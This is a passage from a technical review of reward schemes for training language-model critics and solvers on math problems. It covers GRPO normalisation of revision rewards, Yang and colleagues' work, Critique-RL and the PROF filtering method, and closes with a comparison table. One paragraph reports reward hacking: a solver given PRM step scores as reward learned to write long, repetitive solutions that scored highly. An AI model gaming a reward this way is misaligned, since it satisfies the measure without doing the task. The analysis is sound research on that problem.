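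| Names step 2 | 2 | 0.7 | −1.29 | +0.10 |
| Objects to step 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −2.61 |
| Accepts the solution | 5 | 0.8 | +0.77 | +0.48 |

The revision reward distinguishes the accurate objection from the invented one and even makes the accurate one slightly more likely. This benefit lasts only while some critiques score lower than the accurate one. If two critiques name step 2 and the other six accept the solution, the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58, the same as without the revision reward. The revision reward shrinks the difference in reward from 0.7 to 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. The paper describes putting rewards for solutions and critiques into the same group. Other rewards would then also affect the standard deviation, and some of the reduction could remain.

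Yang and colleagues had a different aim, which was to give less reward to critiques that reach the right verdict by luck. ProcessBench's flaw rates on competition and Olympiad problems contradict their claim that solvers rarely make an intermediate error and still get the right answer.

They report that the revision reward improved both solving and critiquing on 500 MATH problems, even though they sampled only one revision per critique to limit computation. But they scored a critique as right if its verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. A critic that flagged a real error in a solution with the right answer would therefore lose marks in the test as well as in training.

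Dropping the verdict reward would remove the penalty, but it would also remove any incentive to find the error, because the revision reaches the right answer whether the critic names step 2 or accepts the solution. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewards based only on indirect signals, such as whether the revision succeeds, did not produce satisfactory critics.

### Filtering a solver's training solutions

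The method in Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Correctness*, called PROF, applies a similar idea to solvers. It compares the final answer with a PRM's scores and removes solutions on which they conflict. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The solver writes a group of solutions, for example 16, and a program checks their answers.
2. A PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each solution. It penalises solutions with only one step or too many.
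3. PROF keeps a smaller number, for example 8, with as even a split between right and wrong answers as possible.
4. Among right-answer solutions, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among wrong-answer solutions, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages.
5. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining solutions, with rewards that still depend only on the answer.

The main experiments use the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on consensus-filtered data. To see what the filter removes, Ye and colleagues had Claude read 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.3% of those with right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest average PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, whereas a random cut would remove 50%. The flaw rate among the remaining solutions would be about 18%. Claude found no flaw in about two thirds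 of the discarded solutions.

Averaging the step scores may limit the filter's accuracy. If a PRM scores a false step at 0.1 and every other step at 0.95, the average is 0.67 for a three-step solution but 0.91 for one with 20 steps. A long solution with a single clear error could therefore outrank a sound one that the PRM scores at 0.9 throughout. The filter also has the least effect on problems that the solver usually gets wrong. If only 3 of 16 attempts have the right answer, PROF keeps all three, however low their scores.

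Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.7% accuracy across five problem sets when trained on the filtered solutions, compared with 49.9% when trained with ordinary GRPO. When Ye and colleagues instead added the PRM's scores to the reward, accuracy fell to 47.3%, and the solver wrote increasingly long and repetitive solutions that earned high step scores. Claude found flaws in 6% of the right-answer solutions from the solver trained with PROF and 8% of those from the solver trained with ordinary GRPO. Ye and colleagues describe these judgements as approximate.

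PROF does not train a critic, but a developer could use the same rule to choose solutions for a critic to assess. On the figures above, the rule would remove about two thirds of the flawed solutions with right answers, so a critic would no longer lose reward for finding their errors. The remaining flawed solutions would still be labelled "correct". If a critic can't tell whether an answer is right, flagging an error raises its expected reward only when the share of right answers is below a threshold. Lowering the flaw rate from 26.3% to 18% would raise that threshold from 79% to 85%.

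The table compares how each method treats a critic that correctly flags an error in a solution with the right answer. The last row shows what would happen if a developer applied PROF's selection rule to the critic's data.

| Method | Usual effect on the correct flag | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus filter | Ignored if the judge also finds the error, because the filter discards the solution | Punished if the judge misses the error and continuations succeed; rewarded if the judge finds it and all continuations fail |
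| Counting corrected continuations as failures | Rewarded if the error needs correcting to reach the right answer | Punished if the error does not affect the answer, unless relabelling by the PRM catches it |
| SCAN | Punished, because all steps of right-answer solutions count as sound | Ignored if the problem is too hard for the labelling model |
| Critique-reward denoising | Punished relative to accepting the solution, but usually less than before | Slightly reinforced if other critiques in the group do worse |
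| PROF's selection rule | Ignored in about two thirds of cases | Punished in the remaining third |
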